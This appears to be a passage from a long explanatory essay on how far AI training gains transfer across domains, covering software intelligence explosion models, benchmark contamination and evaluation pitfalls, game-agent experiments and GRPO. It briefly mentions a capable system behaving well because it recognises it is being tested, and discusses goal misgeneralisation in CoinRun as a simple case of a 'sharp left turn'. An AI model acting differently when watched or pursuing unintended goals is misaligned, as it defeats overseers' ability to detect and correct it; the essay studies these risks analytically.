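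A serious objection is that AI training differs from evolution in the respect that matters. Natural selection could change only genes and could not correct what a person came to want during life. Developers adjust the same network that later acts, and they can keep training and testing its behaviour as its abilities grow. Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, makes a similar objection. He attributes the sudden rise in human ability to culture, which let each generation keep what the last had learned, and does not expect an equivalent leap in AI training. AI Impacts also doubts that humans owe their success mainly to better individual minds, and suggests that language and group learning may explain more of it.

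This objection weakens the analogy but doesn't remove the underlying worry. Further training helps only if developers can detect bad aims, and a capable system might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

The order in which skills improve may matter too. Ngo told Filan that evolution shaped humans for gathering resources and competing with one another, and much less for mathematics or economics. AI systems might therefore surpass people at useful research sooner than at gaining power, and could help make later systems safe. Filan replied that good safety research requires skilled planning and an understanding of people, which together may also be what makes a system dangerous.

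### How the remaining work limits the speed-up

Uneven skills also limit how much AI can speed up research. A project might need 80 days for writing code and analysing results, and 20 days for choosing experiments and judging what they mean. If AI makes only the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 28 days (8 plus 20) instead of 100, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast as before.

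In general, if a share p of the work speeds up by a factor s, the whole speeds up by 1/((1−p) + p/s). Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. As s grows without limit, the term p/s shrinks to zero and leaves a ceiling of 1/(1−p):

| Share of work that speeds up (p) | Overall speed-up at s = 10 | Overall speed-up at s = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
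| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

More practice at coding mainly raises s, the speed-up on work AI already does, whereas transfer to other parts of research raises p, the share of work it speeds up. Suppose AI already does half the work ten times faster. Making it a hundred times faster on that half would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 2.0, but extending the tenfold gain to 80 per cent of the work would raise it to 3.6. If a system becomes superhuman at only a narrow part of research, further improvement there therefore soon adds little to the overall speed-up.

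The formula assumes that the way research is done stays fixed, but in practice it can change. If writing code takes almost no effort, researchers may test a thousand ideas automatically instead of thinking hard about which ten to test, which in effect raises p. Faster coding can also create new delays, for example if many more experiments need the same chips.

### Returns to software research

Amdahl's law describes a single speed-up. Whether speed-ups build on one another depends on the third premise, for which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, offers a simple model. In the model, AI systems already do every task in AI research and the supply of chips stays fixed, so all further progress has to come from software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data. Eth and Davidson call it a "software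 intelligence explosion" if this progress keeps accelerating.

They illustrate the model with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers make AI twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how much harder the following improvement is:

- If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, they last 3 months and 4.5 months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows down.
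- If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, it lasts 1.5 months, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. On paper, progress becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, physical limits would intervene first.

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time, so progress is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of improving the software, and when r is below 1, each is slower. In the two examples, r is roughly 0.6 and 1.7.

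Progress could still be fast if r were below 1. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next three doublings would take 41, 55 and 74 days, and software would still improve about thirtyfold in just under a year. If r were 3, the next three would take 19, 12 and about 8 days. Governments and safety researchers would have much less time to react in the second case, and that time would keep shrinking.

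Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in research effort behind them. They estimate, with substantial uncertainty, that the efficiency of language models was doubling about every six months. Their estimates of r run from about 1 to 4, which they lower to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for a fixed supply of chips. They consider an explosion plausible, but the adjusted range includes values both below and above 1, so the data do not settle whether one would occur.

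They also examine two obstacles covered by the fourth premise. Fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new model may take months to train. They answer that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the cycle could shorten as software improves. Training time is a particular problem for the indirect route, because a new domain requires another training run and suitable data.

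The model assumes the first premise, because its AI systems can already do all of the research. It does not settle the fifth. Forethought measures software improvements by how much they help with further AI research, so even a very high r would show only that systems were getting rapidly better at that work. Whether they also got better at law or medicine would depend on which skills carried over, or on what people and machines could train them to do.

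## How carried-over gains are measured

Researchers usually measure transfer as Cheng and colleagues did, by comparing a system's scores on unpractised tasks before and after training. A single held-out test cannot show how broadly a gain carries over, so the more careful studies use several, each less similar to the training tasks than the last.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, arrange such tests in a ladder of five levels. They built it for agents that improve by rewriting their own instructions and code while the language model underneath stays the same, but the levels would suit other kinds of training too. One of their games is Combat, a card game in which the player fights a series of enemies and can buy cards and healing between fights. For an agent that has practised on Combat, the levels look like this:

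| Level | What differs from practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Nothing | The same series of fights again |
| G1 | The instance | New fights of the same difficulty |
| G2 | The difficulty | A longer series against stronger enemies |
| G3 | The task, but not the main ability | Farm, a game of planning what to plant and sell |
| G4 | The main ability | Sweepmine, a version of Minesweeper that mostly requires reasoning |

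G0 may look trivial, but it reveals whether later practice has damaged an earlier skill.

Unlike the phrase "out of domain", each level specifies what has changed, but the order still involves judgement. Xu and colleagues class both Farm and Combat as planning games, but someone who thought Combat mainly required arithmetic would draw the line between G3 and G4 elsewhere. A higher level is also not always harder to reach, since one agent that practised on Combat ended up slightly better at Farm than an agent that practised on Farm itself. The ladder also has no level for a change of format, although such a change seems to have contributed to Qwen's fall in tool use after mathematics training.

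### Putting gains on one scale

A rise of ten points can be large or small depending on where it starts. A model that goes from 85 to 95 per cent has removed two thirds of its errors, while one that goes from 20 to 30 per cent has removed an eighth. Xu and colleagues therefore use a headroom-closed index, which measures the gain as a share of the distance to a reference score:

index = (after − before) / (reference − before)

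In Combat, a score of 1 matches a plan found by a search program, and good agents can score higher. The index divides an agent's gain by the gap between its starting score and a reference score, which here is 1.433. At G1, an agent using AHE, a method that edits the agent's prompts, tools and code, went from 0.674 to 1.427, so its index is 0.753/0.759, or 99 per cent. An agent using ACE, which only keeps a written playbook of advice, went from 0.533 to 0.592, so its index is 0.059/0.900, or 7 per cent.

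Readers need the raw scores as well as the index, because the index depends heavily on the choice of reference. The reference of 1.433 matches the final score of HyperAgents, the third method in the comparison, so AHE's 99 per cent means that it nearly equalled the best agent tested, not that it nearly mastered the game. If a stronger agent had set the reference at 2.0, the same improvement would have counted as 57 per cent. The index also becomes erratic when a system starts close to the reference. On Farm, AHE's score at G1 fell from 1.105 to 1.080, and because the reference was only 0.074 above the starting score, this small fall produced an index of −34 per cent.

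Item response theory estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of models together, which helps when many models have taken different tests. Researchers can use pass@k, the share of questions a model solves at least once in k attempts, to check whether training has narrowed the range of solutions the model finds.

### Leaked test questions

Developers usually try to remove test questions from their training data, but their filters mostly look for matching text, so a reworded question that teaches the same solution can still get through. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such questions in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76 per cent of the problems in a test drawn from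 the competition site CodeForces. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of the matches.

They then measured how much such leaks can raise a score. Training Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, raised its accuracy on the other half from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed four reworded versions of each of these questions into 10,000 ordinary training examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than copies trained without the reworded questions.

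The unseen half was held out in the usual sense, so the gain would count as success at G1. But Olmo 3's score on a related test of detective stories stayed flat in both experiments. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, because the model gets better at one benchmark's style of question but not at the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. They recommend reporting a control test from the same domain alongside every main result.

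The control was weak because Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent on the detective stories, where guessing would give about 24. A test that a model can barely do is unlikely to show a modest improvement. The pattern also had an exception in programming. Training on reworded MBPP problems raised the score on a second programming test from 55 to 67 per cent, so practice on near-copies of a test can evidently teach broader skills.

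### Unknown pretraining data

Most developers do not publish their pretraining data, so outside researchers have to check indirectly whether it contained the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model of similar size. Neither model could reproduce the rest of any problem in a newer set.

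Wu and colleagues showed that a before-and-after comparison may not cancel out this kind of leak, even though the model had seen the questions before either test. When they trained the Qwen model with random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, its MATH-500 score rose noticeably, while the Llama model gained little or got worse. Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, and repeated the training on those. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They explain Qwen's earlier gain by suggesting that random rewards had helped it recall answers it had already memorised.

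Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model gained 11.9 points on the same benchmark. It belongs to a later generation that may have been trained on different data, but its gain still calls for more caution than a gain on problems newer than the model.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related training method, recommends several controls that would catch such cases:

- training a comparison model on random or empty information;
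- giving both models the same amount of computation;
- comparing results on older and newer benchmarks;
- repeating the experiment outside the Qwen family.

Models with published training data, such as Olmo 3, allow a more direct check, although the volume of text is still an obstacle. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later training data but only 1 per cent of its pretraining text.

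### Answer format

A model's score can also rise because it learns how to present an answer. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen models that had not been through RL did much worse on MATH-500 when the questions were wrapped in the official chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Much of the apparent gain from RL only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it had already reached without RL when given the bare question. Using the score with the template as the baseline would have made the benefit of training look much larger.

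*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that a Qwen2.5 model improved considerably in mathematics when training rewarded the format and length of its answers without checking whether they were correct. The model also improved on tests released after it was, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gains. Presumably, it could already solve some of those problems and only needed to set out its work properly.

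For a fair comparison, researchers test the original model in several formats and use its best result as the "before" score. They can also train a second copy, rewarding it only for format. If the fully trained model does no better than this copy, its gain is poor evidence of new mathematical skill, let alone of skill that would carry over to law.

### Choosing the winner on the test

Suppose a program tries 99 changes to a system, none of which makes any real difference, and keeps a change whenever it beats the best score so far. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that it will keep about four of them by luck. The final version's score will exceed the original's by about 2.5 standard deviations of the random error. If that standard deviation is 2 points, the system will appear to have gained 5 points.

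The calculation assumes that the errors in the scores are independent. When every version answers the same questions, the errors are partly shared, so the effect is usually smaller. But the calculation also leaves out a disadvantage of real systems, which learn from earlier scores and can tailor later changes to the test.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often changes chosen using one set of examples fail to help on another. In each 200-round run, a small Qwen model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies types of forest. Each method under comparison reused one set of examples to decide which changes to keep. The researchers then checked those changes on a separate set of 50,000 examples. With existing methods, up to 20.7 per cent of the accepted changes did not help on the separate set.

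Sun and colleagues' own method, REUSE, reduced this to zero. It compares the new and old versions on the examples that only one of them gets right, and calculates how likely the new version's lead would be if the two were equally good. REUSE shows the model that proposes changes only which change won, if any, not the scores. It also requires stronger evidence as the rounds and accepted changes accumulate, because each decision gives the model more information about the test. The stricter rule barely lowered performance here, as the final programs came within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. It could lower performance more with a small test, where many real improvements would be too slight to pass.

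The simplest remedy is to hold back a final test and never use it to choose anything. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, and only 60 per cent reported a test of this kind. Even a final test shows only that the system improved. To find out whether the improver also got better, researchers need a swap test, in which the old and new improvers work on the same starting system.

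### Too few runs

Many results on mathematical skill come from AIME, an American competition with 30 questions a year, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on the 2024 competition, changing only the random choices made while generating answers, and scores varied by up to 15 per cent. Averaging many attempts at each question reduces this variation, but some can remain. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), six evaluations of models trained with RL gave scores between 20.4 and 23.3 per cent on the 2025 competition.

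Scores also vary from one training run to another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated training runs that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Their scores on a 1,000-question test varied by about twice the usual margin of error for a test of that size, which is 3.4 points. A study that trains one model on mathematics and another on code could therefore find a difference of several points even if the subject had no effect.

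To distinguish a real gain from run-to-run variation, researchers can repeat the whole experiment, including the training, and be suspicious of any gain smaller than the spread between runs. This is expensive, and few researchers do it. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 22 per cent of the studies tested the results of two or more complete reruns. Small tests are also common. *SelfImprove-Bench* uses five fixed test tasks for each of two of its six games, so those scores can show large effects but not subtle ones.

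### Whether one test predicts another

Even if a gain survives all these checks on one out-of-distribution test, the model may not do well on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They took seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested it repeatedly during training on that dataset and seven others.

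Scores on any two of these tests tend to rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. Boglioni and colleagues removed this shared effect with a partial correlation. They used the model's score on the training dataset to estimate its score on each outside test, then correlated the differences between the actual and estimated scores.

For example, a model that scores 80 per cent on its own dataset might normally score 70 on outside test A and 60 on outside test B. If it actually scores 73 and 58, the differences are +3 and −2. The partial correlation is positive if the differences on A and B tend to have the same sign throughout training, so that the model does better than expected on both tests or worse than expected on both, and negative if they tend to have opposite signs.

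Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in how results on different tests correlated. Two tests could correlate strongly and positively for one model but negatively for another, and the correlations did not strengthen as models got larger. The scores themselves also varied between datasets. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0 per cent on a second and 49.7 per cent on a third, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

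All the tests used a single task, natural language inference, with tiny training sets, and the models learned from given answers rather than through RL, so today's reasoning models may behave more consistently. But this task favours consistency, because the question is nearly the same in all eight datasets. If results do not carry over reliably even there, one good result in a field such as medicine is weak evidence of good results in law or experimental design.

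### What theory can guarantee

Experiments can only cover the tests that someone has thought to run, so it would be useful to have a mathematical guarantee. The best-known one for a change of domain comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who published its standard form in 2010. It limits how badly a system trained on a source domain can do on a target domain:

target error ≤ source error + distance between the distributions + best joint error

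The distance term reflects how differently the rules the system could have learned would behave in the two domains. The best joint error is the lowest total error any single rule could achieve across both domains. If the source error is 5 per cent, the distance term 20 and the best joint error 10, the target error can be at most 35 per cent.

Under the bound, successful transfer requires that the two domains look fairly similar to the system and that a single rule work in both. If the right approach to a mathematics problem is the wrong approach to a witness statement, the joint error is high, and low error in mathematics does not guarantee low error on witness statements.

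Ben-David and colleagues' bound on target-domain error is much less useful for predicting what a language model will do. They derived it for classification with two possible answers. A very flexible system can learn rules that behave differently in almost any two domains, so the distance term becomes large and the bound may not rule out any error rate. Calculating the joint error also requires correct answers from the target domain. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a model may transfer well even when the bound is high.

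Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a guarantee that applies directly to RL on language models. "Non-vacuous" means that it promises more than a trivial result, such as the score from guessing. Their argument relies on compression. A change to a model that takes few bits to describe cannot have memorised the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems, so if it raises the score on those problems, it must have captured something that also works on new ones. Leaving out some smaller terms, the guarantee is:

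accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √(C ln 2 / 2m)

Here C is the size of the change in bits and m is the number of training problems. To keep C small, Zhu and colleagues first trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters by ordinary RL. They trained a second copy to match the first while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values. For mathematics, the change took 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte, and training used 456,285 problems. This makes the penalty in the formula 7.7 percentage points, and the smaller terms add about three more.

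Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and SQL database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's score. This is strong evidence that RL can teach more than the answers to its training problems. But the guarantee covers only new problems from the same distribution, which corresponds to G1 on the ladder.

Zhu and colleagues' second theorem covers other domains. It requires a sample of problems researchers can score from the target domain. They run the trained model on the sample and subtract a margin for chance, about 2.4 points for 4,096 problems with 64 attempts at each. The theorem makes a measurement of transfer more trustworthy, but it can't predict transfer to a domain nobody has tested.

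In nine of the 12 pairings of a training domain with a different test domain, the trained model's guaranteed score was higher than the original model's. The largest gain was 25.9 points on general knowledge after training on mathematics. Training on SQL lowered the score on mathematics by 4.0 points, though some of that loss may come from the safety margin in the guaranteed score.

The gain of 25.9 points is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' small model, which, after training on mathematics, got worse at a group of tests that included law and medicine. Zhu and colleagues, whose general-knowledge set includes both subjects, suggest that mathematical reasoning produces broadly useful internal representations. Answer format could also explain part of the gain, because the mathematics and general-knowledge graders both looked for a final answer in the same kind of box, while the SQL grader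 required different tags. A model that learned from mathematics to box its answers would score higher on general knowledge without reasoning any better. Testing a copy trained only to box its answers would help separate the two explanations.

The same-distribution guarantee requires a very small change to the model, and an ordinary fine-tuning method gave no useful bound for the 4-billion-parameter model. Nobody has shown that such strong compression would preserve the gains in much larger models. The proof also assumes that the original model was fixed before the training problems were drawn, which is doubtful if its pretraining data contained some of them. Both theorems require a reward that can be computed for every answer, which rules out much legal and research work.

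## Experiments with agents trained in games and simulated worlds

An agent that starts with random weights and learns only by playing a game is much easier to study than a language model, whose pretraining data nobody can check in full. Researchers know the game agent's training distribution exactly. They can generate 1,000 levels for training and another 1,000 for testing, and be certain that the agent has never seen the second set. Most experiments of this kind date from 2018 to 2023. More recent game agents start from pretrained models, which makes them far more capable but leaves researchers unsure what the pretraining covered.

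### New levels of the same game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple platform game called CoinRun for this purpose. A character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching any monsters or other obstacles. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 generated levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply. Every agent practised for the same number of steps, 256 million, and then played new levels without further training. The stronger of their two neural networks produced these results, averaged over five repeats of the experiment:

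| Levels in training | Practised levels completed (%) | New levels completed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

With only 100 levels to practise on, the agent could largely memorise what to do in each, which helped little on other levels. The gap between its performance on training levels and on new ones fell below one point with 8,000 training levels. In a maze game that also required memory, this took 64,000 levels.

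The weaker network did as well as the stronger one on new levels after training on 100 levels, but after training on 500 it completed only 70.5 per cent of new levels, about ten percentage points fewer than the stronger one. Extra variety in the training levels evidently helps a stronger network more. Cobbe and colleagues also added variety within levels by making the agents take some random actions during training on 500 levels. This improved performance on new levels more than any of the standard methods for reducing memorisation.

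CoinRun became the first of 16 games in the Procgen benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Agents memorised small sets of training levels in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones.

Another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on an older way of testing game agents. Agents played a fixed sequence of levels and had to complete each one before moving on, much as they do in the Atari games that researchers had long used as a standard test. The agents learned to handle the first several levels and appeared to be making good progress, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general. High Atari scores, including MuZero's, are therefore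 weak evidence of transfer.

Procgen was the basis of a 2020 competition. In *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), its organisers said they believed it was the first to focus on generalisation across a broad set of generated tasks. But these results all concern new instances of a familiar game, the G1 level on the ladder described earlier, so they give no reason to expect an agent trained on CoinRun to be good at mazes.

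### New games in a generated world

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) presented DeepMind's XLand, which varied the game itself. Each task combines a 3D landscape, one to three players, and a goal for each player. Goals are built from simple relations such as holding, seeing, being near or being on something. One player might have to "hold a purple sphere, or stand near a yellow pyramid while the opponent cannot see you". Hide and seek takes only two relations, since one player has to see the other, who has to avoid being seen. About 200 relations are enough for more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

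Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to be useful for training. XLand's training program therefore tested each candidate task before using it. It had the agent play the task ten times, had a player that pressed buttons at random do the same, and kept the task only if:

- the agent rarely scored high on it;
- the agent reliably did better than the random player;
- the random player scored poorly.

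The program trained several agents at once and adjusted the thresholds for each as training went on. From time to time it replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one. The best agent of each generation then helped teach the next, for five generations. Early in training, agents using the full method earned some reward on 84 per cent of test tasks. Without task selection and a second technique that encouraged exploration, agents learned nothing useful.

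The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. Stooke and colleagues tested it on 11,746 tasks kept out of training and on 42 designed by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent earned some reward on 95 per cent of the generated tasks, and on every one that people could complete. It had never played capture the flag, but it could find the opponent's cube and carry it back to its own base.

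The "some reward" standard is easy to meet, because an agent passes if it achieves its goal for just one of the 900 steps in a game. A more demanding measure compares the agent's score on each task with the best score that a mixture of trained agents could achieve. On this measure, the agent scored 112 per cent on the median task and 82 per cent on a task at the tenth percentile, so its performance was reasonably even. On the hand-designed tasks, it met its goal for an average of 585 of the 900 steps.

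The agent often moved objects around until it recognised that it had met the goal, which works in many games but is rarely the most efficient strategy. But about 30 minutes of extra training on a new task greatly improved its score, while an agent trained from scratch often learned nothing in that time.

XLand shows much broader transfer than CoinRun, but its test games were new combinations of familiar parts. The controls, physics, kinds of object and relations in the goals were the same as in training.

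XLand's successor, the Adaptive Agent, had to cope with changes in how its world worked. The Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained it by meta-reinforcement learning. The agent tested hypotheses about unfamiliar rules, remembered what worked, and solved new 3D problems within minutes, about as quickly as people. The team attributes this to a vast and varied set of tasks, a large memory, and a curriculum that favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. This is closer to Sutskever's picture of a quick learner than anything in CoinRun. But the agent learned quickly only at moving around and handling objects in a simulated world, while people who learn quickly there can also learn quickly at school or work.

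### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

In CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents still ran, jumped and dodged competently, but they often missed the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

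The reward was specified correctly, since it came only from collecting the coin. But in training, an agent that aimed for the coin would have behaved the same way and earned the same reward as one that aimed for the right-hand wall, so the data did not favour either aim. The skills were not ambiguous in this way, because an agent that misjudged a jump died regardless of where the coin was.

Training on more levels of the same kind does not stop agents from learning the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that still did so after training on 100,000 levels, although a few thousand are enough for good play on new ones. Those levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position, the one feature that would have distinguished the intended goal from the one the agent learned. Agents missed the coin less often as Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in more of the training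 levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a modest change can be enough. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to collect it wherever it appeared.

That remedy requires the designers to know which feature to vary. The 2023 work tried to avoid this requirement by letting an agent keep learning in the changed levels without any reward, and the agent did go for the coin. But the agent still needed access to the new setting before its final goal was fixed. Developers may not have that access when the new setting is the real world.

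These experiments are the simplest concrete case of the "sharp left turn" that Soares feared, in which skill carries over further than the intended aim. They show that this can happen, although an agent that runs past a coin is very different from a system that conceals its aims. They also make transfer harder to measure, because an agent that runs past the coin may get the same score as one that cannot jump. A low score in a new setting therefore does not prove that a skill failed to carry over.

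### Pretrained models in unfamiliar games

Google DeepMind (2024) built SIMA, an agent that follows typed instructions in commercial video games. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. Its successor, SIMA 2, is built on a pretrained Gemini model. The SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned the model on recordings of people playing and then used RL on tasks that could be checked automatically, in seven commercial games and three research environments.

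The team tested SIMA and SIMA 2 on two games that neither had trained on. ASKA is a Viking village-building game that first went on sale in 2024, and MineDojo is a set of Minecraft tasks, such as collecting coal or fighting a zombie. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA's in each game. Of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA completed only two at least once, while SIMA 2 completed 26.

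For comparison, people who had played video games but not these two succeeded at 32 per cent of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19 per cent of a sample of Minecraft tasks on their first attempt. The team suggests that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching this level, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, because people tended to run out of time whereas the agent tended to explore badly. A more basic difference is that after two or three tasks, the people had learned how the game worked and no longer counted as beginners.

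SIMA 2 could also improve in a new game, ASKA, but only with further training. One Gemini model set it tasks and another scored its attempts from 0 to 100. The agent at first reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but eventually passed them all. No person had to demonstrate the tasks or write a reward for each one, although the improvement relies on Gemini's own scoring. The result is also evidence of learning in ASKA rather than of transfer to it.

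A second experiment did test transfer. The agent practised in realistic city scenes created by Genie 3, a model that generates 3D worlds from a description, and the researchers then tested it in natural landscapes. Its scores rose on nearly all the practised tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tasks in the landscapes, where it had not practised. For example, practice at finding a sweet in a shop apparently helped it find a mushroom in a wood. Most of these tasks involved reaching a particular object, so the scenery changed much more than the skill did. Google DeepMind has since released a more advanced generator, introduced in *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), that should make it easier to vary the tasks as well.

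When Google DeepMind announced *SIMA 2* (2025), it acknowledged that the agent has a short memory and struggles with long tasks. Less than a year later, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) described agents that completed a very long task in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. The researchers put four copies of a general-purpose coding agent into a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. This requires 13 major steps, each depending on earlier ones. The agents divided up the work, wrote 2,783 short programs to control their characters, and won after 27 hours and 605 deaths.

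Nobody had built these agents for Minecraft or given them a strategy, and they worked some things out as they played. They attacked a dragon for hours, but it kept recovering until one agent noticed that crystals on nearby towers were healing the dragon and found a way to climb up and destroy them. The agents planned and learned from feedback over more than a day, in a task quite unlike ordinary software work.

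This result is weaker evidence about transfer than it looks, because the base model's training data probably included many online Minecraft guides that describe the dragon and its crystals. The agents also received the state of the game as text and could give commands such as "walk to this point", so they avoided the visual and motor problems that SIMA 2 faces. Faldor and colleagues report a single run, on the Easy setting, and do not compare models that had different training. The run shows that a general agent can now complete a long task without task-specific engineering beyond the software that connects it to the game. It does not show whether the agent's skill came from training on code, training on text about Minecraft, or both.

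### From game agents to language models

The CoinRun experiment gives unusually direct evidence that variety causes transfer. All the agents practised for the same number of steps. Those with more levels therefore practised each one less, yet they did better on new levels. This supports the view that companies could produce general skill by training language models in enough different environments, though there are several reasons to be careful about extending the result that far.

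XLand's tasks form an almost continuous range. Stooke and colleagues checked that small changes to a landscape or goal only slightly changed how hard it was to navigate or to earn a reward, so the training program could nearly always find a task slightly beyond the agent's current ability. No one has a similar way to move in small steps from solving equations to judging a witness's credibility, or to score the tasks in between. Adding a thousand coding environments may be more like adding CoinRun levels that all have the coin at the right end.

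An agent that starts from scratch also has to learn from its levels that walls are solid and that falling is dangerous. A language model has already read about both, so it may need far less variety in its training to learn a new kind of task. SIMA 2 could follow instructions in French, German, Mandarin and emojis although its game training used only English, so pretraining must have supplied that ability. But pretraining alone was not enough to play the games well. Without game training, the Gemini model on which SIMA 2 is based succeeded at only 3.2 per cent of tasks in the training environments, and a larger Gemini model at 7.0 per cent.

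Finally, training a pretrained model on games can weaken abilities it already had, an effect that experiments with agents trained from scratch cannot show. The SIMA Team mixed ordinary pretraining data into the game data to protect the model's other abilities, but after training, SIMA 2 scored lower than the original model by 8 per cent in programming, 15 per cent in competition mathematics and 20 per cent in graduate-level science, each as a share of the original score. The team calls these reductions modest, and they may be for an agent meant to play games, but the same training that improved performance in games the model had never played also damaged its reasoning elsewhere.

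## Experiments that train language models in one domain and test them in others

Researchers can rarely control a language model's pretraining data, but they can choose what to train it on afterwards. In the experiments in this section, they train a model further in one domain, such as mathematics, and test it in others. The results in those other domains range from large losses to large gains, and the choice of starting model explains much of the variation.

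### One step of training

Most of these experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL method that compares each of a model's answers with its other answers to the same problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at adding up the prime numbers below 20. Two attempts end in 77 and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is 0.43. GRPO gives each attempt an advantage:

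advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

This comes to +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The training program then adjusts the model to make every token (a word or part of a word) in the correct attempts slightly more likely and every token in the wrong attempts slightly less likely. A larger advantage changes these likelihoods more, up to a limit that keeps any one step from changing the model too much. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which avoids the extra computation of a second network.

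If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Search-RSI* (2026), on agents that search for information, reports this with a fixed set of practice tasks. As the average reward approached 0.7, most groups of attempts had identical outcomes and stopped contributing to training.

GRPO also gives every token in a correct attempt the same credit, so it cannot distinguish the step that solved the problem from habits such as working in stages, checking the result or putting the final answer in a box. If a habit is more common in correct attempts than in wrong ones, training strengthens it. Many such habits are not specific to mathematics, so strengthening them can improve or worsen a model's answers in other subjects.

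### From mathematics and code to medicine and law

Hu and colleagues have produced some of the strongest evidence that gains stay in or near the domains a model was trained on. They compared 18 public models with the versions those models were built from. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the domains the developers had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on knowledge-intensive tests of medicine, law, finance and fact-checking.

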